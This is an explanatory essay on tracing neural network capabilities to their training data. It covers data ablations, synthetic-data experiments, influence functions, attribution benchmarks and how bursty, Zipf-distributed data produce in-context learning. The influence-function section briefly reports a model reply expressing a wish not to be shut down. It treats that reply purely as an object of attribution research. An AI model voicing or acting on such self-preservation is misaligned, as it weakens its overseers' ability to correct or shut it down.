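# Which training data give neural networks their capabilities

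## What it means to say that a capability comes from the training data

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers choose the form of the function, set the weights to random values and run an automatic procedure that adjusts them until the function's outputs fit a large set of examples, the training data. Nobody writes the rules the network uses to translate a sentence or add two numbers. Networks trained on text can produce grammatical sentences, solve word problems and pick up a new task from a few examples in their input. Researchers can test which properties of the training data produce these abilities by changing the data and training again.

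People want to know which training data produce which capabilities for several reasons. A developer who knew this could predict what a planned model will be able to do before paying to train it. Text is also running short. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the supply will be close to exhausted by 2028, so it would help to know which parts of text give models their abilities and whether something cheaper could replace them. People worried about misuse want to keep a model from gaining a harmful ability by leaving out the data it would come from. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the makers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, already exclude viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans. Linguists and psychologists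 can control everything a network learns from, which they can't do with a child, so what a network learns from a given amount of language bears on old arguments about what children must themselves bring to learning it.

### How training works

Training proceeds in small steps. Each step runs the network on a batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the right ones. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. An algorithm called the optimiser then uses the gradient to adjust all the weights slightly in a direction that should lower the loss.

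A language model works on tokens, the words or pieces of words into which software cuts a text. At its core, as Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, describe it, is a function from a list of tokens to a list of scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. A separate procedure turns the scores into probabilities and picks the next token. In next-token prediction the loss on a text of N tokens is

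loss = −Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), for i from 1 to N,

which is low when the model gave a high probability to each token that in fact came next. Nothing in the formula mentions grammar or arithmetic. A model that gives "57" a high probability after "23 + 34 =" gets a lower loss on texts where that sum occurs, and that is all the pressure there is.

Pretraining is the first stage and usually by far the largest. In most cases, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge corpus. For example, in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of mostly web text, then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of instructive and specialised material, although they were not trying to compete with the best models of that size. Post-training comes later and uses much less data. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns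 to reproduce chosen answers. In reinforcement learning, it generates answers, and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token in the input and revises these lists layer by layer. Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, an attention head computes how relevant each earlier token is and adds information from those tokens, weighted by relevance, to the token's own list. So when a name occurs a second time, the network can draw directly on whatever followed it the first time. Recurrent networks, an older design, process a sequence one item at a time and have to compress everything so far into a state of fixed size.

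### Capabilities, facts and prompts

A capability is something a model can do reliably on new instances of a kind of task. Harding and Sharadin explain why it must be reliable by imagining a program that picks every token at random. The program has some chance of answering any question correctly, but nobody would say this gives it an ability. The instances must be new because a model may have memorised the ones it was trained on. Harding and Sharadin cite a finding that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect pairs, so a high score on those pairs would have been poor evidence of causal reasoning.

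A model can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model outputs 57 without adding anything. Harding and Sharadin propose testing for such cases by varying the input. The output should change when something relevant to the task changes, such as 23 becoming 24, and stay the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the wording ("the sum of 23 and 34"). They concede that a purely behavioural test cannot distinguish two processes that agree on every input.

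Saying that a network has a capability involves some choice about how reliably it must succeed and on which inputs. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets a threshold on the probability of success to exclude lucky guesses. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) offers the form "model f has capability g over domain A", which requires the inputs to be specified. The domain also limits claims about which data a capability came from. If a network can add two-digit numbers but fails on five-digit ones, an account of where its addition came from explains only two-digit addition.

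A stored fact is a single item that the weights hold, such as the capital of France. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, tested for such items with "closed-book" questions, which a model can answer only from information in its weights. A capability also works on instances that were never in the data. A model could store the multiplication table up to twelve as 144 facts, but it would need a capability to multiply two numbers that appear nowhere in the corpus. O'Brien and colleagues separated facts from capabilities by removing documents related to dangerous biology from the training text. The resulting models lacked the facts, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities, and could still use the missing information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt. So the facts had come from the filtered documents, while the capability of reading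 a passage and working from it had come from elsewhere in the corpus. Evidence about where a model's knowledge comes from therefore does not automatically apply to its capabilities.

Some behaviours appear under some prompts and not others. A model may fail a problem when asked only for the answer but solve it when asked to write down the steps. Harding and Sharadin would say this model has the capability, because their account requires only that it succeed reliably under some set of conditions. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) is stricter. It counts a capability as present only if performance holds up on average over a range of prompts and survives small rewordings, and as latent if it takes a special prompt or an intervention on the network's internals to bring it out. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) requires only that a simple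 readout from some intermediate layer give the right answer, whatever the final output is. The looser definitions seem more useful for tracing abilities to data, since whatever training put into the weights is there whether or not a particular wording brings it out. But they need to exclude cases where the prompt is so detailed that it supplies the method itself, because the model's success is then due to the person who wrote the prompt.

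### Acquired, or only drawn out

When a score jumps after some stage of training, it is tempting to conclude that the data of that stage produced the capability. This may be wrong. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a latent capability and an absent one can look identical before fine-tuning, because the model fails the test either way. The difference lies in how much information the further training has to add. They measure it by going through the training examples in order and adding up how much worse the model predicted each answer, just before learning from it, than the finished model predicts the answers to fresh examples:

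EDL = Σᵢ [lossᵢ (before training on example i) − average loss of the final model on new examples].

The total measures, in bits, how much usable structure has passed from the data into the weights. Random labels give a total near zero because they contain nothing that helps with new examples. Training may need very little data to draw out a capability the network already has, but to teach a new one it must transfer all of the content from the data. The paper works with theory and toy models.

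Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, quantified a similar idea in real models. The hypothesis is that a language model gets almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly determines the format of its answers. They looked for the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it can use the model's weights without counting them towards its length. Any prompt, training examples or small set of extra weights in the program do count. They tested mathematics with GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The best score they could get from Olmo3-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, was 1.1% with random weights and 67.6% after pretraining.

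The three pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation, so a plain prompt would not have revealed this. Yet for the largest of them, Olmo3-32B, a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes, the size of a short paragraph of plain text) was enough to reach 72.2%. It is hard to believe that English and grade-school arithmetic could fit into so little space, so nearly everything behind the score must have been in the weights already.

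Post-training greatly reduced the information needed to reach the ability. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed a program of about five million bits to attain its best GSM8K score; after post-training, programs longer than about ten thousand bits hardly helped. The post-training data included GSM8K's own training questions, which could explain part of the effect, and every program length is an upper bound, because a shorter program may exist that nobody has found. In SmolLM3, a smaller model, post-training also raised performance on the same problems from 58.4% to 82.8%, so it did more than uncover existing ability. Critics of the hypothesis had objected that a few examples rarely bring a model to its best performance. Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer that the claim has to name a target score, since the last few points may require far more information than the first seventy.

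Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, instead consider which behaviours a model can produce in practice, within a finite budget of samples and search. Mere possibility is too weak a test, because a language model gives some tiny probability to almost any string. Training that makes behaviours already within the budget more frequent is elicitation, and training that brings new ones within it is creation. Li and Liu accept that the distinction depends on the budget. A solution that turns up once in a thousand attempts counts as within reach if the budget allows a thousand attempts. Researchers still dispute whether training on reward ever does more than elicit.

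### Necessary, sufficient, or only faster

"This kind of data gives rise to that capability" can mean that the capability never appears without the data, that the data are enough to produce it, or that they merely bring it on sooner. An invented example shows how these differ. Suppose a researcher wants small networks to answer sums in words, such as "thirty-four plus fifty-two", with the answer in digits. She has sums in digits, a glossary that pairs number words with digits, and counting lists (1, 2, 3 and so on). None of this contains a sum in words. She trains a fresh network on each of four mixtures:

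| Training text | Correct on sums in words | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Digit sums, glossary, counting lists | 95% | 100 million |
| Digit sums, glossary | 95% | 300 million |
| Glossary, counting lists | 1% | no success after 10 billion |
| Digit sums, counting lists | 1% | no success after 10 billion |

The digit sums and the glossary are both necessary here, and together they are sufficient. The digit sums alone are not sufficient, because a network trained on them without the glossary fails. The counting lists are neither necessary nor sufficient, but they reduce the training needed to a third.

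Suppose she had been short of money and had stopped every run at 200 million tokens. Only the network trained on all three kinds of text would have succeeded. The one trained on digit sums and the glossary but no counting lists would have failed, and she would have reported that counting lists are necessary. Her conclusion therefore depends on how long she trains the networks, which is a problem when the models are large and every run is expensive. It also depends on what else is in the mixture. If she adds receipts with amounts in words and totals in digits, a network may learn from those instead, and the digit sums would then no longer be necessary. In a corpus as varied as the web, many sources can probably substitute for one another in this way, so removing any one of them would show little.

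The work on cellular automata by Lee and colleagues is a real example of training data that seems mostly to accelerate learning. Cellular automata are grids of cells that change by simple local rules, and the patterns they produce have no meaning. The researchers trained models on 164 million tokens of these patterns before training them on language. These models then needed up to 1.6 times fewer tokens to reach the final loss of models trained only on language. The patterns are not necessary for learning language, since the language-only models learned it too, and they cannot be sufficient, since they contain no words. But the models that started on automata still predicted text somewhat better at the end of training, and longer training on language alone might or might not close that gap.

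### What the data cannot account for alone

Whether training data are sufficient for a capability can depend on the kind of network being trained. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues trained networks on sequences of labelled handwritten characters. With the right distribution of characters, transformers learned to classify characters that were not in their training data, using examples in the same sequence. Recurrent networks with the same depth and number of weights, trained on the same data, never rose above chance despite a wide search over training settings. Transformers trained on the wrong distribution also failed. In this experiment, neither the data nor the architecture was enough alone, though a single set-up can't establish that no recurrent network can learn this way.

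The training objective matters because it determines which errors add to the loss. In the experiment by Chan and colleagues, the loss depended only on the label of the final character, whereas next-token prediction on the same sequences would have penalised errors at every position. The optimiser matters too. Donoway and colleagues include the optimiser, its step size and how that size changes over time in their definition of the training algorithm, because the amount a model absorbs from a given dataset depends on all of them. Steps that are too large make the weights oscillate, and training for too long on too few examples can make a model memorise them and do worse on new ones.

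Scale, meaning the number of weights and the amount of training computation, also affects what a network can do. The GPT-3 paper found that prediction loss falls smoothly, as a power law, as training computation increases. Performance on particular tasks can improve less smoothly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) shows eight tasks on which models performed at chance up to a certain size and well above chance beyond it. The larger models had typically also used more training computation, so size may not be the whole cause. Scale can also change how much particular data matters. The study of protein language models cites work by Rathi and Radford (2026), who removed a subject from the training text of models with up to 1.8 billion weights and found that this reduced performance on the subject more in larger models. If this holds more widely, experiments on small networks,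 which are the ones most researchers have the resources to repeat, will tend to underestimate how much a missing kind of data reduces a large network's performance.

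## How experiments trace a capability to its data

Retraining a large language model without some of its data can cost as much as the original run, and a researcher who wants to compare ten kinds of text would need ten such runs. Researchers therefore use cheaper methods, though each limits what the results can show. They repeat only part of the training, train small networks on synthetic data, estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining, or combine several experiments in one run.

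### Removing or rewriting data

In a data ablation, researchers remove or alter part of the training data and retrain the model to see what changes. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, divide the procedure into three stages. The researcher first picks test questions that the model answers correctly at one checkpoint (a copy of the network saved during training) but not at the previous one. Next, she searches the documents the model trained on between the two checkpoints for ones that could have taught it the answers. She then replaces those documents and repeats that stretch of training from the earlier checkpoint. This requires the original documents in their original order and the optimiser's internal state, so it only works for models whose makers publish all of these. Nadkarni and colleagues used OLMo 2, in versions with about 1 billion and 7 billion weights.

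The first case study tested whether a model learns a simple fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, from documents that mention both names. Replacing those documents, between 0.5% and 4.7% of the total depending on the model and the stretch of training, lowered accuracy on the facts. But accuracy stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above what a program would get by always giving the most common answer. When the researchers replaced every document that mentioned either name, the models did not learn the facts at all. This replaced between 17.3% and 43.7% of the documents, which might simply have damaged the models, but scores on all the other facts hardly changed. When the researchers brought documents with both names forward from the next stretch of training, the models learned many of the facts early, but not all.

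The second case study used multiple-choice exam questions, which often contain no pair of names to search for. Nadkarni and colleagues found documents with BM25, a keyword search that scores documents by the words they share with a question, and replaced the 1,000 best matches for each question. They also tried the reverse, bringing matching documents forward for questions that the model would otherwise learn later. These are the accuracies for the larger model, where guessing would give about 25%:

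| Question set | Newly learned questions, data unchanged | Matches replaced | Not yet learned questions, data unchanged | Matches brought forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 84.8% | 46.8% | 13.6% | 53.7% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 78.0% | 65.3% | 14.9% | 34.5% |
| SciQ (science) | 80.6% | 50.6% | 11.9% | 59.4% |

The documents clearly matter, but they do not account for everything the models learned. Some of the knowledge may have come from earlier training, which the researchers did not change, or from combining several documents. The searches were also imprecise. When Nadkarni and colleagues had GPT-5 judge a sample of the matched documents, it rated between 9.8% and 61.3% of them as containing enough information to answer the question, depending on the question set and the search method. I expect the search to be even harder for capabilities, because one can look for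 documents that mention Paris and France, but it is much less obvious which documents teach a model to carry out an argument in several steps.

### What to put in the gap, and what to compare with

If a researcher only deletes documents, the network trains on fewer tokens, which might itself lower its score. Nadkarni and colleagues replaced the deleted documents with documents from the next stretch of training, and in over 96% of cases the replacement had exactly as many tokens as the original.

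The choice of substitute also determines what the experiment tests. Replacing a document about Paris and France with an unrelated one removes both the pair of names and a sentence of the form "X is the capital of Y". Replacing it with a document that states the same kind of relation about other places removes only the pair of names. Nadkarni and colleagues tried both and found similar drops in performance, so the drops seem to come from losing the specific pair. A substitute can also teach the capability under study. If computer code is replaced with mathematics and the score on reasoning problems does not fall, code may not help with reasoning, or mathematics may help just as much.

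Experiments that remove a large amount of data need a further control, in which the researcher removes the same amount of text at random. Suppose a model scores 70% on some task, 60% after losing all its code, and 62% after losing an equally large random part of the corpus. Only two of the ten lost points are then specific to code. Test questions that the removal should not affect, like those about the other facts in the first case study, can also serve as a control. They are easier to find for facts than for a broad capability, which almost any task might draw on.

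Each condition needs several runs because two networks trained on the same data can differ. The cause is usually the seed, the number that fixes the random initial weights and the order of the examples. Nadkarni and colleagues found differences even when they held all of this constant, which they attributed to splitting the training across many processors. They had selected the questions in the table's second column because the model had just learned to answer them, so its score in the original run was 100% by construction. Repeating the run on unchanged data gave only 78% to 85%. If they had compared the altered runs with the original, they would have attributed up to 22 points of noise to the missing documents.

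### Training on artificial data

A researcher can avoid searching a corpus by writing a program that generates all the training examples. She picks a capability, varies one property of the generated data while holding the rest fixed, trains a fresh network at each setting, and tests it on new instances. Chan and colleagues ran an experiment of this sort with sequences of handwritten characters. Because the researcher knows everything the network has trained on, she can rule out contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data.

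Ye and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models only on generated grade-school math word problems, and the models could solve some problems that needed more steps than any in their training data. So data of this kind are sufficient for that capability, at least in that network. The experiment can't show that a model trained on web text acquires the capability in the same way, since web text offers many other ways to learn it.

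Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, tested whether the result carries over to an ordinary corpus. They replaced 0.09% of the training text for a 1.5-billion-weight model with Ye and colleagues' problems. The model became much better at such problems than one trained without them. It too could solve some problems longer than those it had trained on, though this effect was small. A model with 546 million weights also picked up the capability from the same mixture, but one with 179 million did not.

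### Influence functions

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, do this without retraining. Imagine giving one training example slightly more weight in the average loss and letting the network settle into the weights that are now best. Its influence is the rate at which the loss on a chosen test item, the query, changes as a result:

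influence(z, q) = −∇loss(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇loss(q)

Here z is the training example and q is the query. The training gradient, ∇loss(z), measures how the loss on z changes with each weight. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which measures the loss's curvature in each direction. Multiplying the training gradient by the inverse of H converts it into a change in the weights, which is small in directions where the loss curves steeply and large where it is nearly flat. The test gradient, ∇loss(q), converts that change into a change in the loss on q. The minus sign is there because training moves weights against the gradient. A negative influence means that giving z more weight in training would lower the loss on q, so the example helps. Removing one of n examples takes away a weight of 1/n, so the predicted change in the loss on q is −influence/n. Some papers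 define influence by removal and leave out the minus sign.

The arithmetic is easiest to see in a model with a single weight θ, which it outputs as its prediction every time. Its training data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and its loss on a number x is ½(θ − x)². The average loss is lowest at the mean, so training gives θ = 4. The gradient for the number 10 is then 4 − 10 = −6, and the Hessian of the average loss is 1. The 10 has a weight of 1/4 in that average, so the estimate is that removing it lowers θ by 6/4 = 1.5, to 2.5. Retraining without the 10 would actually give θ = 2, the mean of 1, 2 and 3. The estimate is too small because it uses the Hessian for all four numbers. Removing the 10 leaves only three quarters of that Hessian, and dividing 1.5 by 3/4 gives the true change of 2.

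The query adds a second error because the formula treats its curved loss as a straight line. Suppose the query is the number 5, where the trained model has a loss of 0.5 and a gradient of −1. The influence of the 10 is then −(−6)(1)(−1) = −6, and the formula predicts that removing the 10 will raise the loss by 1.5, to 2. The loss actually rises to 4.5. With a million training numbers, both errors would be negligible if only one number were removed, but removing a fifth of them together would still shift the mean by a quarter more than the estimate.

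Neural networks also break the assumptions behind the formula. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) explains that the formula requires the network to be at a true minimum of the loss, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Training usually stops before reaching such a minimum, and the loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. The standard repairs make H invertible, but the result no longer estimates the effect of removing the example and retraining. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) therefore interprets an influence score as the trained model's response to extra weight on a sentence, and makes no claim about retraining without that sentence.

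The effect of removing a training example is different from the effect of giving it more weight, even when a researcher can compute both exactly. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, tested this on a simple image classifier whose training loss has a single true minimum. Ranking the training images by one effect gave a different order from ranking them by the other. Two attribution methods can therefore give different results without either being wrong.

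The Hessian is also too large to compute in full. For a model with 52 billion weights, it would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) makes the calculation feasible by ignoring interactions between layers. It then builds each layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has a trillion entries, but the two small matrices have only a million each. Another pass over the data corrects the estimated curvature along the main directions.

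Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) describes influence calculations for models with up to 52 billion weights, compared with hundreds of millions in earlier work. A small fraction of the training sequences accounted for most of the influence on a typical output, although no single sequence contributed much. The kind of sequence that was most influential changed with model size. For a reply expressing a wish not to be shut down, the top sequences for an 810-million-weight model merely shared phrases such as "continue existing", while those for the largest model dealt with survival and with AIs that have humanlike emotions. Other researchers have since applied influence functions to reasoning and, in Mechanistic Data Attribution, to components inside the network.

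### How well attribution predicts retraining

Researchers usually check an attribution method with the linear datamodeling score. They remove many random subsets of the training data, retrain the model once for each, and measure how well the method's predictions rank the resulting losses. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that the score assumes that the effect of a subset is the sum of the effects of its members.

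Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, ran this check on EK-FAC and another widely used method, TRAK. When they removed a random 1% of an image classifier's training data, existing methods scored only about 0.25. On Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned on instructions, existing methods did no better than chance. Their own method scored 0.96 and 0.97 on the two models. It computes the exact derivative of the query's loss with respect to each example's weight by working backwards through every step of the actual training run, without using the Hessian.

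The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods, because Ilyas and Engstrom fixed all the randomness in training and asked what would have happened in that particular run, whereas the older methods aim to predict the average over many runs. Still, anyone who used the older methods' scores to decide which data to delete would have been badly misled. Each query to the exact method takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and its predictions get worse as the share of data removed grows towards 20%.

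Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, checked the exact calculation against 300 retrained models. It scored above 0.99 on a language model with 92 million weights, whether they removed 1% or 5% of the data. On an image classifier it scored 0.91 for 1% and 0.78 for 5%. When they used 50 backward passes instead of 500 to cover 500 queries, the language model's score fell to 0.39. For the language model they traced only a short fine-tuning stage on 2,048 passages, so the near-perfect score is weak evidence about pretraining on billions of tokens. Tracing a capability also depends on the effect of removing a whole kind of text, and a random 1% of the data will rarely contain all of any one kind.

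Sindlinger and colleagues tested only whether the training examples with the highest influence scores are the right kind. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a given grammatical construction. They kept the test items that only the full model got right, so that the removed sentences must have made the difference, and looked at the ten most influential training sentences for each. With the best method, up to 86% of these contained the construction for sentences like "There are few cars", but only 30% did for reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself". A plain keyword search found reflexives every time. Many of the apparent misses were still related to the query, however. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could plausibly help a model with "The boy hurt himself". Influence functions can therefore help researchers find candidate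 data, which they can then test with an ablation.

### Several experiments in one run

Bordt and Pawelczyk reduced the compute needed for real retraining by putting ten experiments into a single pretraining run of 210 billion tokens. Each experiment altered its own small part of the data and had its own outcome. Together they altered 1.8% of the tokens. One was the test with mathematics problems, and another inserted the answers to benchmark questions. Repeating the answers four times raised the score on those questions by about one percentage point, and repeating them 144 times raised it by 19. Five of the ten were replications of experiments that other researchers had done in separate runs, and all five gave the same qualitative results.

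The experiments might affect one another. Bordt and Pawelczyk call them independent if the outcome of each has the same probability distribution regardless of which others are present. To test this before the main run, they propose continual pretraining dependence testing. They train a checkpoint of an existing model for a few more steps on a mixture containing about 1% data from one experiment, then measure the outcomes of all the experiments. They repeat this for each experiment, and once with all of them together, to produce a table of how each intervention affects each outcome.

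They first tried the test on benchmarks that ought to affect one another. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points, so the test can detect an interaction. They found no significant interactions among their own experiments, though the test did not suit the experiment on verbatim memorisation. The full run also did little harm to the model's general performance. The model scored 55.15% on 10,000 unrelated questions, against 55.51% for the same model trained without the experiments.

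Training for a few steps from a late checkpoint could miss interactions that build up slowly or happen only early in training. The bigger limitation is that Bordt and Pawelczyk's approach suits questions about what a small addition can teach better than questions about what a large part of the corpus contributes. Inserting a few million tokens about invented people leaves the rest of the model much as it was, but removing all computer code might change every other outcome, and they advise against sharing a run between experiments in such cases.

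### When either of two sources is enough

Suppose a corpus contains school textbooks and posts from a homework forum, and each has enough worked examples to teach long division. Suppose a second skill needs both, because the textbooks explain a notation that only the forum applies. With invented figures, the results of removing each source would be:

| Training text | Long division | Second skill |
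|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and forum | 95% | 95% |
| Textbooks only | 95% | 1% |
| Forum only | 95% | 1% |
| Neither | 1% | 1% |

Removing either the textbooks or the forum alone doesn't lower the score on long division, but removing both lowers it by 94 points. A researcher who removed one source at a time would find no source for the capability. For the second skill, each removal lowers the score by 94 points, so someone who added up the effects of removing each source would credit the two with 188 points in total.

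Influence scores have the same weakness, because they predict the effect of removing a group by adding up the effects of its members. If each textbook page matters little while the forum is there, and each post matters little while the textbooks are there, the predicted effect of removing both is small too. The removal test in *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) has a similar problem with information in prompts, because it counts a passage as having no influence if the passage merely supports an answer that the model would give anyway.

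If removing a source has no effect, the network may therefore still have learned from it, and the source might even be sufficient alone. The capability might also be lost in a corpus with fewer alternatives. A developer who finds that removing either the textbooks or the forum does no harm can't conclude that removing both would be harmless. Similarly, if a developer filters out a dangerous kind of document and the capability remains, that filter was not enough, but a wider one might work. A drop in the score is easier to interpret. With proper controls, it shows that the removed data contributed something the rest of that mixture did not supply within the training given.

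Real corpora seem to contain a lot of this redundancy. Misra and Mahowald (2024) removed phrases such as "a beautiful five days" from the training text, and the networks still handled them, apparently because they had learned from related constructions. Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, along with many that mentioned only one, and accuracy on such facts fell by less than four points, from about 20%. But a filter that missed some of the targeted sentences would produce the same pattern, and they suspect this happened with sentences like "There are few cars", which their models still got right after the removal.

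One remedy is to train a network on each source alone, which would show that the textbooks and the forum are each enough to teach long division. Another is the Shapley value, which averages the effect of adding a source over every order in which the sources could be added. The textbooks add 94 points if they are added first and nothing if they are added second, so their Shapley value is 47 points, and so is the forum's. This divides the credit fairly, but calculating it exactly requires training a network on every combination of sources, which means 1,024 training runs for ten sources. Researchers more often remove a whole subject from the corpus, which takes out many of the possible substitutes together.

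## Why clustered and rare items produce learning from context

A language model can pick up a new task from examples in its prompt, such as sorting film reviews under newly invented labels, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning and contrast it with in-weights learning, in which a model answers from information that training has stored in its weights. Before GPT-3, researchers produced in-context learning by designing the training for it. They paired items and labels afresh in every training sequence, so that only the examples in the sequence could supply the answer. GPT-3 gained the ability from training to predict ordinary text. Chan and colleagues suspected that ordinary text already resembles those designed sequences in some ways, and they identified three properties that might produce in-context learning.

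### Three properties of ordinary text

The first is burstiness, the tendency of an item to occur in clusters instead of evenly over time. *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (Zhao, Qu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a medical term that appears often in medical articles and rarely in general texts. The surname of a minor character in a novel is burstier still, since it may occur two hundred times in that novel and in no other book.

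Word frequencies are also very uneven. They roughly follow a Zipfian distribution, in which

frequency of the item with rank x ∝ 1 / x^α,

where rank 1 is the most common item. If the exponent α is 0, all items are equally common. If it is 1, which is about right for natural languages, the second most common item occurs half as often as the first and the hundredth occurs a hundredth as often. In a vocabulary of 12,800 items with α = 1, the ten most common items account for about 29% of all occurrences, while the rarest accounts for less than one in 100,000.

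The third property is that the link between words and meanings isn't fixed. "Bank" can mean the side of a river or a place that lends money, and "sofa" and "couch" mean the same thing. But a word usually keeps one meaning within a document.

Together, these properties make it useful to look back at earlier text. A network cannot learn much about a rare surname from the rest of the corpus. But when the surname appears, it has often appeared a page earlier too, in a passage that explains who the person is.

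### The experiment with handwritten characters

Chan and colleagues tested the idea on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. A training sequence consists of eight images, each followed by its numeric label, and then a ninth image, the query, whose label the network has to predict. Each character keeps the same label throughout training, unlike in the earlier designed training.

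In a bursty sequence, the query's character occurs three times among the eight pairs. A second character also occurs three times, so a network that copied the most frequent label would be right only half the time. In a non-bursty sequence, the images are random draws from the whole set. In the following examples, letters stand for characters and the labels are invented:

| Sequence | Eight image-label pairs | Query | Answer | Where the network can find it |
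|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bursty | K 417, T 82, K 417, R 1033, T 82, K 417, M 9, T 82 | K | 417 | Context or weights |
| Non-bursty | D 610, T 82, W 1204, B 77, R 1033, P 358, M 9, H 1511 | K | 417 | Weights only |
| In-context test | X 0, Y 1, Y 1, X 0, X 0, Y 1, X 0, Y 1 | Y | 1 | Context only |
| In-weights test | H 1511, B 77, M 9, D 610, T 82, P 358, R 1033, W 1204 | K | 417 | Weights only |

The network can label the query in a bursty sequence in two ways. It can remember from earlier sequences that K is 417, or it can find the other Ks in this sequence and copy the number that follows them. In a non-bursty sequence it almost always has to rely on memory, because eight random draws from 1,600 characters include the query's character only about once in 200 sequences. A network that had memorised every label would therefore get both kinds of sequence right without in-context learning. If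 in-context learning appears anyway, it must have been easier to learn than the labels were to memorise.

The in-context test uses two characters that were not in the training data and randomly labels one 0 and the other 1 in each sequence. Chan and colleagues looked only at the network's scores for 0 and 1, so guessing is right half the time. In the in-weights test, the query's character does not appear in the context, and guessing is right about 1 time in 1,600.

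### What each change to the data did

A larger share of bursty sequences improved in-context learning and worsened in-weights learning. The remaining experiments kept the share at 90%. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, which makes each one rarer, had both effects too. Chan and colleagues then rotated and mirrored the images to get 12,800 classes, and in-context learning improved again. Some characters look the same after a rotation, so they had several labels, which may have contributed to the improvement. In-context learning needed both burstiness and a large number of classes.

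They then tested changing meanings by giving each character several possible labels. The program picked one at random for each sequence and used it throughout that sequence. More labels per character led to more in-context learning. More variation within a class had the same effect. They raised this variation from a single image per character, to copies with added noise, to all 20 drawings. The result surprised them, since variation makes a character harder to recognise. The variation seems to have hampered memorising more than comparing images.

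In these experiments, in-context learning improved at the expense of in-weights learning, but large language models have both. Chan and colleagues therefore made some of the 12,800 classes more common than others, with frequencies that followed a power law. With an exponent of 0, which makes all classes equally common, the networks learned in context and memorised nothing. As the exponent increased, in-context learning declined and the networks memorised the common classes. At an exponent of 1, they did well on the in-context test and also knew the labels of the ten most common classes. They did not memorise the rare classes at any exponent. An exponent of 1 also matches natural language, but Chan and colleagues call this a coincidence and note that the best exponent may differ in other training regimes.

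The two-way test also makes this result look stronger than it is. When Chan and colleagues let the networks choose among all possible labels, the overall patterns were the same, but the networks trained at an exponent of 1 did relatively poorly in context. They were less likely to answer with a label from the sequence, so they often did not use the context even though they could use it to choose between two labels.

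### Why rare items favour the context

*The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024) reproduced the main results in a much simpler setting. The network had two attention layers with one head each, followed by a small classifier, and the items were random points scattered around the centre of their class. Reddy explains the trade-off between memorising and in-context learning by which one develops faster. The network develops both independently until the loss is close to zero and little error is left to learn from. More classes and more variation within them slow down memorising, while more copies in the context speed up in-context learning.

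The race between memorising classes and learning from context also explains why a distribution with an exponent of 1 allows both. Common classes recur often enough for the network to memorise them early. The many rare classes keep the loss high until the network learns to use the context, and after that training no longer pushes it to memorise them. With a much steeper distribution, the rare classes contribute too little to the loss to have this effect.

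The trade-off between learning from context and memorizing arises because each strategy makes the other unnecessary, not because the network lacks room for both. Reddy mixed sequences that a network can solve only from memory with sequences of new classes with random labels, which it can solve only from the context. The same small network learned both strategies.

*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) gives a theoretical reason why rarity matters. For a class with N training examples, the in-weights predictor's error approaches the best possible value at a rate of 1/√N. On that estimate, a class with 100 examples has ten times the excess error of a class with 10,000. The in-context predictor's error has a floor that depends on the number of irrelevant labels in the context, however common the class is. Relying on the context is therefore better for rare classes,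 and relying on the weights is better for common ones.

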